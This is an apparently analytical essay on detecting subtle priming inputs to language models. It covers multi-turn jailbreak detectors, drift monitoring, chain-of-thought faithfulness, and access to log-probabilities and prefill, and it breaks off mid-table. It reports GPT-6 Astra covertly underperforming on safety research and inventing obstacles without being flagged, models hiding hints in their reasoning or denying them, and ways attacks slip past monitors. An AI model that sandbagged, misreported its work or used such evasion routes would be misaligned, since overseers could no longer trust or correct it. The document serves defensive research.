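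Another kind of detector performed worse when given the conversation history. GradSafe, developed for single prompts, pairs a prompt with the opening of a compliant response and calculates the gradient, the direction in which training on that pair would change the model's parameters. It then measures the cosine similarity between this gradient and an average gradient for unsafe prompts. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) applied GradSafe to each message, to groups of consecutive messages, or to all the user's messages at once. When this produced several scores, they used the highest.

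Using three messages at a time, the method separated 537 human-written attacks from artificial harmless chats with an AUC of 0.98. Against 2,000 real conversations, the AUC fell to 0.76. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the artificial chats flagged 90.9% of the real ones, which would make the detector useless in practice.

The artificial chats were polished, stayed on topic and mostly had two turns. The real chats matched the attacks in length and included role-play, emotional messages and sensitive questions. A few also contained jailbreak templates, so some alarms counted as false may have been correct, but there were too few of these chats to explain a 91% false-alarm rate.

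The effect of longer context depended on the attack and the model. These are the AUCs against the real conversations:

| Attacks and model | One message at a time | Three messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

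Crescendo is an automated attack that starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates. An AUC of 0.31 means that a successful Crescendo attack usually looked less suspicious to the detector than an ordinary conversation. The users' messages in these attacks were calm and formal, and the harmful content appeared mainly in the model's answers, which the detector didn't read. Low-complexity primes also tend to be calm and ordinary, so this is the most worrying result for detecting them from the user's messages alone.

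Sheta and colleagues attribute the decline on Llama to dilution, in which harmless messages pull the combined gradient away from the unsafe direction. Qwen showed no such decline, although detection there was close to chance, so dilution is at best part of the explanation. Dilution does fit Hu and colleagues' finding that averaging the turns missed many attacks. A detector seems to need a representation that keeps the earlier turns distinct. It also needs realistic harmless conversations to set its threshold, which may matter more than the choice of detector.

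### Explicit rules and cues

A monitor can check a conversation against written rules instead of learning from sequences of embeddings. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, defined 15 facts that software can look for in each exchange, such as a harmful objective in the user's message or procedural detail in the model's answer. Ten rules combine these facts. Four apply to a single turn, and six have the form $F(H \land X G)$, meaning that condition $H$ holds at some turn and condition $G$ holds at the next. Every rule requires evidence that the model helped, so a harmful request that the model refuses can't trigger an alarm.

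On three sets of conversations, SpecGuard had F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.98 and flagged 3% to 11% of the negative cases. Adding the six cross-turn rules to the four single-turn rules caught 172 more harmful conversations in the English part of one benchmark, with only 14 more false alarms. Both runs used the same facts, so this gain must come from the cross-turn rules. Each alarm also shows which turns and which rule triggered it, which an embedding score can't do. For detecting priming, the weakness is that someone has to describe the suspicious behaviour in advance. An irrelevant remark about koalas matches none of the examples above, and a rule broad enough to include it would flag a lot of normal conversation.

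In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to list any of 11 signs of manipulation before it answers, including claims of authority and gradual escalation. The model then weighs an innocent and a hostile reading of the conversation and decides whether to help, respond cautiously or refuse. Seven multi-turn attack methods succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 74.9% against the undefended model and 31.4% against the best alternative defence. The trained model still complied with 93.3% of sensitive but harmless requests. Five of the seven methods were also used to produce training data, so the average partly measures resistance to familiar attacks.

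### Changes across a whole service

The second timescale is that of the whole service, where an operator can compare this week's inputs or outputs with a baseline from a normal period. Because this compares two large collections of text, it can reveal a change even when no single conversation looks suspicious.

Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, describe a method that the monitoring company Fiddler AI had been running for 18 months. It uses k-means clustering, which divides a set of points into a chosen number of groups around central points. The steps are:

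1. Embed the baseline texts, divide them into clusters and record the share of texts in each cluster.
2. Embed the new texts and assign each one to the nearest of the existing cluster centres.
3. Compare the new shares with the old ones.

For the comparison, they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the old and new shares and $M$ is their average, it is:

$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$

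Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same whichever distribution comes first. If two clusters' shares change from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.010 nats.

The researchers tested the method by changing the mix of topics in newsgroup posts and of groups mentioned in online comments, and by comparing food reviews from different years. Embeddings from OpenAI's models and Google's Universal Sentence Encoder detected these changes reliably, while an older method based on single words did poorly. Using more than about ten clusters brought little further improvement. The tests covered only large, ordinary shifts.

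One Fiddler customer, an online design platform, monitored 1.3 million search queries over ten weeks. Drift rose in the fifth week and stayed high, and most of the rise came from one cluster of queries that were gibberish or not in English. The method showed when something changed and which queries to examine, but it took a human investigation to find the cause, a change in how the platform's own software processed such queries. Users of the system asked for help with this kind of investigation, so Fiddler added sample texts and a list of typical words for each cluster.

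A two-sample test estimates how often two random samples from the same traffic would differ as much as the two weeks' texts do. In a simple version, the operator measures the distance between the two weeks' average embeddings, then pools the texts, divides them at random into two new groups many times, and measures the distance each time. If only 1% of the random divisions produce a distance as large as the real one, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A more general version, maximum mean discrepancy, can also detect changes that leave the average unchanged, such as a wider spread of subjects.

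Gupta and colleagues mention such tests but did not run them. Using either tests or clusters to find priming campaigns is a proposal, and judging by the arithmetic, it would be difficult when primes are rare.

### Why rare primes disappear in an average

Suppose that every embedding has length 1, that the average embedding in a normal week is $\mu$, and that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of this week's inputs are primes with the embedding $v$. The new average is $(1-\varepsilon)\mu + \varepsilon v$, so it has moved by:

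$\varepsilon \lVert v - \mu \rVert \le 2\varepsilon$

The average moves by at most $2\varepsilon$ because $v$ has length 1 and $\mu$ has length at most 1, so they are at most 2 apart. If 1 input in 10,000 is a prime, this limit is 0.0002.

Chance alone would usually move the average embedding further than the primes would. With a million inputs a week and an average embedding of length 0.7, random variation typically moves the average by about 0.0007, even if the users and their interests stay the same. They also change from week to week, and a school holiday would probably move the average far more than the primes would. An operator who knew the direction of $v$ could do better by measuring movement in that direction only, since the random variation is spread over hundreds of directions. But an operator who knew that much about a prime could search for it directly.

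Large clusters have the same problem. If all 100 primes in a million inputs fall into a cluster that normally holds 10% of the traffic, its share rises by about 0.009 percentage points, which is less than the random variation of about 0.03 points.

Very small clusters are more promising. If a cluster that normally receives 10 inputs a week receives 110, chance can't plausibly explain the increase. An operator might look for new groups of nearly identical messages, especially from accounts that have little else in common. This would need thousands of clusters instead of ten, and it would only work against a campaign that reuses similar text. It would miss an attacker who rewords the same prime by hand each time, or one who succeeds with a single message.

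### Reading input and output drift together

Comparing inputs with outputs can narrow down the cause of a change. The readings below follow from how the measures work, but they are a proposal for where to look first, and each pattern has several possible causes:

| Inputs | Outputs | Likely explanations | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Stable | New users who ask for similar things in another style or language; attacks that the model refuses as usual | Read examples from the clusters that grew |
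| Stable | Changed | A changed model, new standing instructions or different settings; a prime in documents that the monitor doesn't embed | Repeat a fixed set of prompts |
| Changed | Changed | New users with new subjects; a large campaign that works | Compare accounts, dates and wording |
| Stable | Stable | Normal use; a campaign too small to detect | Check individual conversations |

The second row matters for planted text. If a seller adds an empty but flattering phrase to a popular product page, thousands of shoppers may receive altered recommendations even though their questions haven't changed. The affected share of outputs could then be far above 1 in 10,000, but a monitor that embeds only the shoppers' questions would detect no input drift. Embedding the retrieved pages as well would help distinguish this case from a change in the model.

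Running a fixed set of prompts every week is an easy way to tell changes in the model from changes in how people use it. If the answers change by more than they normally do between repeated runs, the model, its instructions or its settings must have changed. If the answers stay the same while the service's outputs drift, the users or the documents have changed. The set should include some multi-turn conversations, because a change may make the model easier to shift after several turns without affecting its answers to single questions.

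## Does the model's written reasoning reveal the prime?

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows which words changed its answer, whereas embeddings can show only that the conversation has changed. Reasoning models write a chain of thought, a series of working notes, before they answer. A person or a second model can read these notes for signs that a stray remark affected the answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it accurately reflects what led the model to its answer.

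### The hint test

The usual test of faithfulness has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

If the model switches its answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and its reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those cases, the mention rate is 25%. The other 800 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect on the answers.

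*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as example answers that followed a positional pattern. These features shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. The wrong answer could come from an expert, the model's own supposed earlier reply, a visual pattern, data attached to the question, grading code or improper access to the answer key. By Young's account, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omissions. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more but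 still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

### Newer models

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), the newest from early 2026. Across 498 questions, the models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the overall mention rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

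These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that models became more open about hints in a year. DeepSeek R1's rate was 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader standard, and the model itself may have changed. Comparing models within Young's test gives better evidence of progress. The newer DeepSeek and Qwen models had higher rates there than the older ones, though that is only two pairs.

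The rates also depend heavily on what counts as a mention. The Claude judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method counted any telltale phrase as a mention and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models:

| Source of the hint | Switched answers | Mention rate, Claude judge | Mention rate, phrases first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
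| Expert's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grading system | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Improper access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The reasoning probably often named the expert and then gave other reasons for the answer. A bare mention is enough for someone looking for a prime, because it shows which words to remove in a control prompt, so the higher figures may be the more relevant ones. But Young's advice to choose models by their mention rates seems premature, since Qwen3.5 27B ranked seventh of the 12 models by one method and first by the other.

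Some of the switches must also be due to chance. Moving the hinted option to the top of the list, the weakest of the six hints, produced only 186 switches in about 6,000 attempts. If chance alone produced that many switches for every kind of hint, and the reasoning never mentioned the hint in those cases, removing them would raise the lowest rate in the table from 35.5% to about 50%. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) released a filter that makes such comparisons less sensitive to cases dominated by noise.

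A monitor that reads only the final answer can also miss signs of the hint. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where the model chose the hinted option. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used them in its reasoning in 93% of cases but never in its answers.

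Young calls this gap suppression in *Lie to Me*, but final answers normally leave out most of the reasoning. The search also included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", so some matches probably had nothing to do with the hint. Counting the same words in runs without a hint would show how many. Still, anyone who can read only the final answers will miss most of the mentions.

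### Hints are easier to mention than primes

Most of these hints are not strictly priming inputs. An expert's opinion can be a good reason to change an answer, and even a stolen answer key is evidence of what the answer is. Such hints also give the model something to discuss, unlike a fondness for koalas, so models probably mention plain primes less often.

Models mention subtler hints less often. When Young moved the hinted option to the top of the list, 38% of the affected cases had no related words in either the reasoning or the answer, compared with 2.4% when the hint was an expert's opinion. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), three small models almost never mentioned the black squares that marked the suggested option. Young also cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but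 fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Models may be more likely to mention a cue that seems wrong than one that seems harmless.

The experimenters also had the advantage of knowing what the hint was. A monitor in normal use has to pick out any mention of the prime from everything else the reasoning discusses, without knowing what the prime is.

Written reasoning can also omit what influenced an answer when researchers have not planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found models giving the same answer to logically contradictory versions of ordinary test questions, with different reasoning each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

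### What an unmentioned hint means

The hint test includes only cases where the model's answer moved to the hinted option. So when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the hint still influenced the answer, unless the switch happened by chance. Asking the model about the hint may not help. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models denied seeing any hint while using it.

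Reasoning that mentions no prime is only weak evidence that no prime affected the answer. Suppose that primes changed 10% of a model's answers and that the reasoning never mentions a prime that had no effect. If the reasoning mentions the prime in 70% of the changed answers, an answer whose reasoning mentions no prime still has a 3% chance of having been changed by one. If it mentions the prime in only 25% of them, the chance is 8%, only slightly below the original 10%.

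Zaman and Srivastava object to a different inference, from an unmentioned hint to unfaithful reasoning. They argue that written reasoning is a compressed account of a computation spread across the whole model, so it can be accurate as far as it goes and still leave out the hint. To test this, they separated two routes by which a hint $h$ could raise the probability $p$ of the hinted answer:

$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$

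$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$

Here $x$ is the question alone, $x_h$ is the question with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ are the reasoning the model wrote without and with the hint. Suppose $p(x, c)$ is 10%. If adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises this to 25%, the direct effect is 15 percentage points. If removing the hint but keeping the reasoning the model wrote with it gives 30%, the indirect effect is 20 percentage points.

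When the hint was an expert's opinion, the indirect effect was statistically significant in all three small models, even when the reasoning never mentioned the expert. This is good evidence that the reasoning is more than a justification written after the fact. However, a monitor would struggle to detect the hint's influence, because reasoning that leads towards the hinted answer without mentioning the hint looks like any other argument for a wrong answer.

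Zaman and Srivastava also ran each question many times and checked whether at least one run mentioned the hint. When the hint was the expert's opinion, the share of questions with at least one mention rose to nearly 90% after 16 runs for Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. They take the rise as a sign that the reasoning written in a single run is incomplete. However, if each run independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 runs would produce at least one mention 89% of the time, regardless of why the other runs omitted it.

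Their judge model was also poor at this task. Only 36% of the reasoning it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and 16 runs give it 16 chances of a false alarm. Extra runs made little difference in the small models for the black squares and the attached data, so repetition is least useful for the subtler cues.

### Comparing answers instead

A control prompt avoids these problems because it lets researchers compare the model's answers without relying on its reasoning. Suppose a model recommends a certain product in 14 of 20 runs when a page contains an empty flattering phrase, and in 3 of 20 when neutral text of equal length replaces it. A difference that large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand such comparisons. The phrase had an effect even if none of the 40 pieces of reasoning mentions it. Researchers using the hint test also have to compare answers to find the influenced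 cases before they examine the reasoning.

The difficulty is knowing what to remove. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a way to automate the search. Software generates concepts that might affect a decision, varies them in the input, and reports those that make a statistically significant difference but rarely appear in the reasoning as a justification. For example, it found a bias in Claude Sonnet 4's decisions on loan applications. The method can find only the concepts that the software generates, but it needs no access to the model's internals.

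A recent case at OpenAI shows that comparing a model's work under different task descriptions can reveal a problem that its written reasoning doesn't. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's account of sessions in which GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of them, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to do poor work, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it as misalignment. When the researchers then gave the model matched coding tasks, it met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as work on capabilities.

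The description acted much like a prime, since it changed the quality of the work on otherwise matched tasks. The reasoning was of some use because it sometimes contained a brief ethical doubt, but that doubt alone would not have revealed the size of the effect.

### Less reasoning to read

Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

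One of these trends is that models can do more reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to.

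OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what makes models easier or harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Base models that predict text better can solve more problems without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and training on text written by other models can both give a model more control over what its reasoning contains. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

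They also call both abilities imperfect proxies for how much a monitor would miss. The Russian business magazine Инк reports in its summary of the study that models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors. For simple primes, the ability to work without written reasoning probably matters more than this control. A person who mentions koalas by accident hasn't told the model to hide anything, but if the model answers without written reasoning, a monitor has nothing to read. Many primes may never have needed a written step, since a model can choose a pronoun or guess a favourite food without one.

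### Why the check is still worth running

OpenAI reported in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. That report predates the decline measured in 2026, but AISI still considers such monitoring useful, according to 凤凰网. The model has already written its reasoning by the time it answers, so the only extra work is reading it. When the cue appears explicitly in the reasoning, a person can see immediately what to test.

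A remark mentioned in the reasoning still needs testing, because the model may discuss it and then rightly ignore it. With 40 runs per comparison, testing every request would multiply the computation by about 40. Testing only the 1% of requests whose reasoning mentions a suspicious remark would add 40%. Testing a small random sample of the other requests would help estimate how many primes the reasoning leaves out.

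Developers can also help keep the reasoning informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that rewarding a model for answers that look good can change its reasoning too, because largely the same parameters may produce both. Repeatedly using the reasoning to find and fix flaws in training could have a similar effect. Developers can also use a smaller model that reasons at greater length. Инк reports that OpenAI found such a model is easier to monitor and can sometimes match a stronger one that writes less, but needs more computation.

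## What is gained by withholding token probabilities and prefill?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withhold log-probabilities and refuse prefill, which is text the user supplies as the beginning of the model's answer. Withholding log-probabilities makes it harder to refine a prompt over many trials, but it doesn't stop a hand-written prime that works the first time. Refusing prefill blocks one kind of simple, hand-written input.

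Interfaces differ in how much access they give, and some combine several of these kinds:

| Access | What a user can see or do |
|---|---|
| Full logits | See the score of every possible next token, often more than 100,000 of them |
| A few top log-probabilities | See how likely the leading candidates were at each position |
| Adjustable token biases | Add a number to the logits of chosen tokens to make them more or less likely |
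| Text alone | See which tokens the model picked, and estimate probabilities by repeating the request |

### Why a score helps a search

Suppose a model's log-odds of complying with a request are −10, a probability of about 0.0045%. An attacker changes one word, and the log-odds rise to −9.5, or about 0.0075%. If the interface returns the relevant log-probabilities, the attacker can see the improvement with one query per version. If it returns only text, both versions produce a refusal almost every time, and the attacker would need about a million answers to each to detect the difference reliably. Twenty improvements of this size would raise the probability to 50%, so an attacker who can detect small steps has a great advantage.

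An attacker who sees only text can still run cruder searches. Rajeev and colleagues' CatAttack search only needed to know whether DeepSeek V3's answers were wrong. An attacker can also search against one model and try the results on another. Some of the problems altered to mislead DeepSeek V3 also caused errors in DeepSeek R1. Withholding log-probabilities therefore makes refinement harder but doesn't prevent it.

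Withholding token probabilities does not prevent hand-written primes, which need no refinement. An irrelevant remark about koalas changes the probabilities by the same amount whether or not the interface displays them, and someone can write it without knowing what token probabilities are.

### What log-probabilities reveal

Log-probabilities also carry information about the model and its hidden instructions. At the last step, a model multiplies a list of $D$ activations, $h$, by a fixed list of numbers $w_i$ for each token $i$ to get that token's logit. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels the total in the softmax formula:

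$\ln p_i - \ln p_j = z_i - z_j = (w_i - w_j) \cdot h$

Each difference therefore measures $h$. About $D$ well-chosen differences determine $h$ up to a fixed linear transformation, and the rest of the vocabulary adds no further information. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, calculate that about 4,600 log-probabilities would be enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has 100,277 possible tokens. They rely on an earlier estimate of $D$ by Finlayson and others, who inferred this design detail of a closed model from outside.

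Nazir and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the log-probabilities at successive steps of an answer. The table shows how often the reconstruction matched the hidden prompt exactly, with an earlier method that reads only the model's text for comparison:

| Target and evidence | Prompts like those in training | Coding prompts | Conversational prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
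| Llama 2 Chat, text only | 21% | 17% | 1% |
| Llama 2 Chat, log-probabilities from 32 steps | 45% | 57% | 10% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, log-probabilities from 32 steps | 33% | 22% | 5% |

Withholding log-probabilities would make hidden prompts harder to recover, but some can still be recovered from the model's text output alone. Recovering a prompt helps with priming because an attacker who knows the developer's instructions can write a prime to suit them. Nazir and colleagues point out that prompt recovery might also help defenders detect malicious prompts.

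Users can sometimes recover token probabilities that an interface withholds. Nazir and colleagues describe an interface that returns only the most likely token's log-probability but lets users adjust token biases. By observing how the biases change the model's choice, a user can work out the other tokens' log-probabilities. Each tenfold increase in precision takes only a few more queries per token. A provider that wants to keep log-probabilities private therefore has to consider which ones it returns together with whether users can adjust biases.

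Providers could also partly restrict access to log-probabilities by limiting the number of requests for them. In the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user of Google's interface reported reaching a daily limit on such requests after three calls. A higher limit could slow a search that needs thousands of queries while still letting a developer inspect a few answers. But an attacker might spread the queries over several accounts, and the limit would not affect hand-written primes.

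### What OpenAI and Google return

The public record doesn't establish that providers withdrew log-probabilities because of research on extracting information from models. Google introduced log-probabilities on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for developers, in July 2025, more than a year after Finlayson and others published their estimate. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to see why a model chose one word over another. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes a setting that returns the top 1 to 20 candidate tokens at each step.

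Google's newer models then stopped returning log-probabilities. Users in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that requests to the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, which had worked until that day, now produced an error. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked whether this was a bug or a decision. A reply on Google's developer forum said, without giving a reason, that the change was intended and that log-probabilities are "no longer returned for 3.X models".

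For OpenAI's models, access to log-probabilities depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so developers can't get log-probabilities from them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it, which implies they can return log-probabilities when reasoning is off. OpenAI's guide doesn't give a reason for the restriction either.

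In the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one developer traces the lack of log-probabilities back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Another had used log-probabilities to judge how confident a model was in its answers, and lost that measure when switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini.

### What outside auditors lose

A provider can still read its own models' logits, so it can run detectors such as Candogan and colleagues' classifier of the first output tokens. Customers and independent researchers can't run these detectors if the interface returns only text.

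Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, show what full logits can add. The usual way to test a model against jailbreaks is to count how many succeed, which reveals nothing about what happened while the model was writing. Park and colleagues made two lists of words and phrases, one typical of refusals ("sorry", "cannot") and one typical of compliance ("certainly", "here's"), and converted them to tokens. At each step $t$ they computed a margin:

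$S_t = \text{mean logit of compliance tokens} - \text{mean logit of refusal tokens}$

Each mean covers the ten highest-scoring tokens on its list. The model leans towards compliance when the margin is positive and towards refusal when it is negative. If the compliance tokens average 6 and the refusal tokens average 8, the margin is −2. The researchers recorded $S_0$, the margin before the first token of the answer, and $\bar{S}$, the average margin over the whole answer.

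Raw margins aren't comparable between models, so the researchers placed the successful attacks on a scale from harmful to harmless requests:

$\text{position} = \frac{M_{\text{successful}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}{M_{\text{harmless}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}$

Here $M$ is the average of either $S_0$ or $\bar{S}$ over the successful attacks, all harmful requests, or harmless requests in the same format as the attack. A position of 0 means the successful attacks look like harmful requests in general, and 1 means they look like harmless ones.

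The tests covered four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three kinds of attack, with 60 harmful requests for each combination of model and attack. A role-play template succeeded about equally often on Llama 3.1 8B (55.0%) and Qwen2.5 7B (58.3%), but during the answer, the successful attacks were at 0.84 on Llama's scale and only 0.31 on Qwen's. Models with similar attack success rates can therefore fail in different ways, although the uncertainty is large with so few requests.

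The scale also has a built-in limitation, which Park and colleagues acknowledge. If an attack nearly always succeeds, the successful attacks include nearly all of the harmful requests, so their position on the scale must be close to 0. If an attack rarely succeeds, the position depends on a handful of answers. The most extreme value in the study, 3.80, came from five successful attacks.

The margin distinguished successful from failed attacks reasonably well after five tokens, with an AUC of 0.771. Searching for refusal keywords did almost as well, at 0.748. The logits probably help mainly by giving a warning before the answer is finished.

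Park and colleagues used that warning to stop an answer if the margin had not turned negative within the first five tokens. Averaging their results over the four models shows that the rule's success depended heavily on the kind of attack:

| Attack | Success without the rule | Success with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play template | 57.9% | 3.3% |
| Strings found by the GCG algorithm | 43.8% | 18.8% |
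| Manipulation over several turns | 17.1% | 17.1% |

The rule prevented none of the multi-turn attacks, which are the closest of the three to ordinary conversation. It also stopped 46.0% of harmless requests written in the format of an attack, although a modified version reduced this to 12.6%. The reported rate for plain harmless requests was zero. This is surprising because there is no obvious reason why the first five tokens of a helpful answer would lean towards refusal. The rule therefore needs testing on a wider range of harmless requests.

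The usual limit of 20 log-probabilities per position is far too low for calculating this margin. In a simulation on Llama 3.1 8B, only 2% to 3% of the 51 refusal tokens listed for that model were among the 20 most likely at a given step, or about one on average. The most likely tokens are mostly words that fit the current sentence. After "the capital of", for example, they will be names of countries, and "sorry" will be far down the list, though it still has a logit.

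With only the top 20 tokens, the sign of the margin agreed with the full calculation 52% to 58% of the time, little better than chance. Even the top 200 were not enough for the GCG attacks. Candogan and colleagues' detector worked to some extent with five log-probabilities per position, but the margin depends on particular tokens that a short list may omit. An interface for approved auditors could return only the margin, which would reveal much less than the full logits.

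Auditors also lose an efficient way to detect unannounced changes to a model. A provider might update a model without changing its name, or a company that rents out an open model might substitute a compressed version to save money. Suppose such a change raises the probability of one answer from 50% to 55%. With text alone, an auditor would need about 1,600 answers from before the change and 1,600 from after it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With access to token probabilities, the auditor would see the answer's log-probability move from −0.69 to −0.60, and would need only a few repeated readings to check that the shift exceeds the normal variation between requests.

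Text-only testing can still detect large changes, especially if the tester pools answers to many prompts. It is least efficient for rare behaviour. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Some providers have also removed temperature, a setting that controls how random token choice is. Google ignores the setting from Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards, and plans to return an error for it in later generations. OpenAI doesn't support it when reasoning is on. Testers therefore can't reduce the randomness to make two versions easier to compare, or increase it to make rare answers more common.

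Log-probabilities would be less useful for reasoning models even if providers returned them. The probability of an answer $a$ depends on all the reasoning $c$ that the model might write first:

$p(a) = \sum_c p(c)\, p(a \mid c)$

Withholding token probabilities makes less difference to both auditors and attackers when the model reasons before answering. Suppose that the reasoning leads to answer A in 70% of runs and to answer B in 30%, and that the model is 99% sure of its answer by the time it gives it. A single run would show a probability of 99% for one of the answers, although the overall probability of A is about 70%. Even with token probabilities, an auditor or attacker would have to run the model many times to estimate that overall probability.

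### Removing prefill

Prefill had ordinary uses. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends it for skipping introductory remarks, keeping a character consistent in role-play, and producing a fixed format such as JSON, a common format for structured data. If a developer supplies the opening bracket of a JSON object, the model continues with the data instead of introducing it.

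Prefill lets a user write the beginning of a compliant answer, and a model's first few tokens strongly influence the rest. This requires no search or log-probabilities. A user could instead ask in the prompt for the answer to begin with particular words, but the model can decline to write them. With prefill, those words are already part of the answer, so the model has to contradict that opening to refuse.

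Anthropic has removed prefill from newer models. According to the *Model Migration Guide*, a reference for developers, prefilled answers produce an error on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.7*, a third-party guide, reports the same for that model. Developers usually use structured output instead, where they specify a format and the software makes the answer fit it.

Google made a similar change. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it rejects any request that ends with text in the model's role, and it has announced that the rule will apply to all future Gemini models. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists removing prefilled turns as a step in moving to that model. For developers who used prefill to control the output format, Google recommends structured output or a standing instruction. These guides cover how to update software, and neither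 company's reason for the change is clear from them.

Removing prefill takes away a direct way to influence the model's answer. Developers lose little if structured output meets their needs, but it is a poor substitute for prefill when the model has to keep a character's voice. Safety researchers lose a way to test whether a model can recover after a harmful opening. The model may still be vulnerable to such openings after prefill is removed, so a provider could keep the feature available to approved testers.

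### When the user controls the model

None of these restrictions protects an open-weight model. Whoever runs the model can write the beginning of the answer, and can read and change every logit before the software picks a token. Any protection has to come from the model's training.

Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Deflection*, trained models to resist an attack that manipulates the logits to force a compliant opening and suppress words associated with refusal. A model trained only to refuse has little defence, because the attacker can suppress the refusal at every step. The researchers instead taught models to continue with harmless information on a related subject. For example, a model under attack that was asked how to steal from a museum would describe how museums protect their collections.

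They began with 100 harmful instructions and had GPT-4o turn each into a harmless question on the same subject. They combined each instruction with 34 compliant openings, which gave 3,400 examples, and used 2,890 of these for training and the rest for evaluation. Each example contained a safe answer and a harmful one that started with the same opening. The training rewarded the model for preferring the safe answer, so it had to learn to choose safe content after it had apparently agreed to help.

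The researchers then tested the models with 520 harmful requests. These are the success rates of the attack:

| Model | Original | After deflection training |
|---|---|---|
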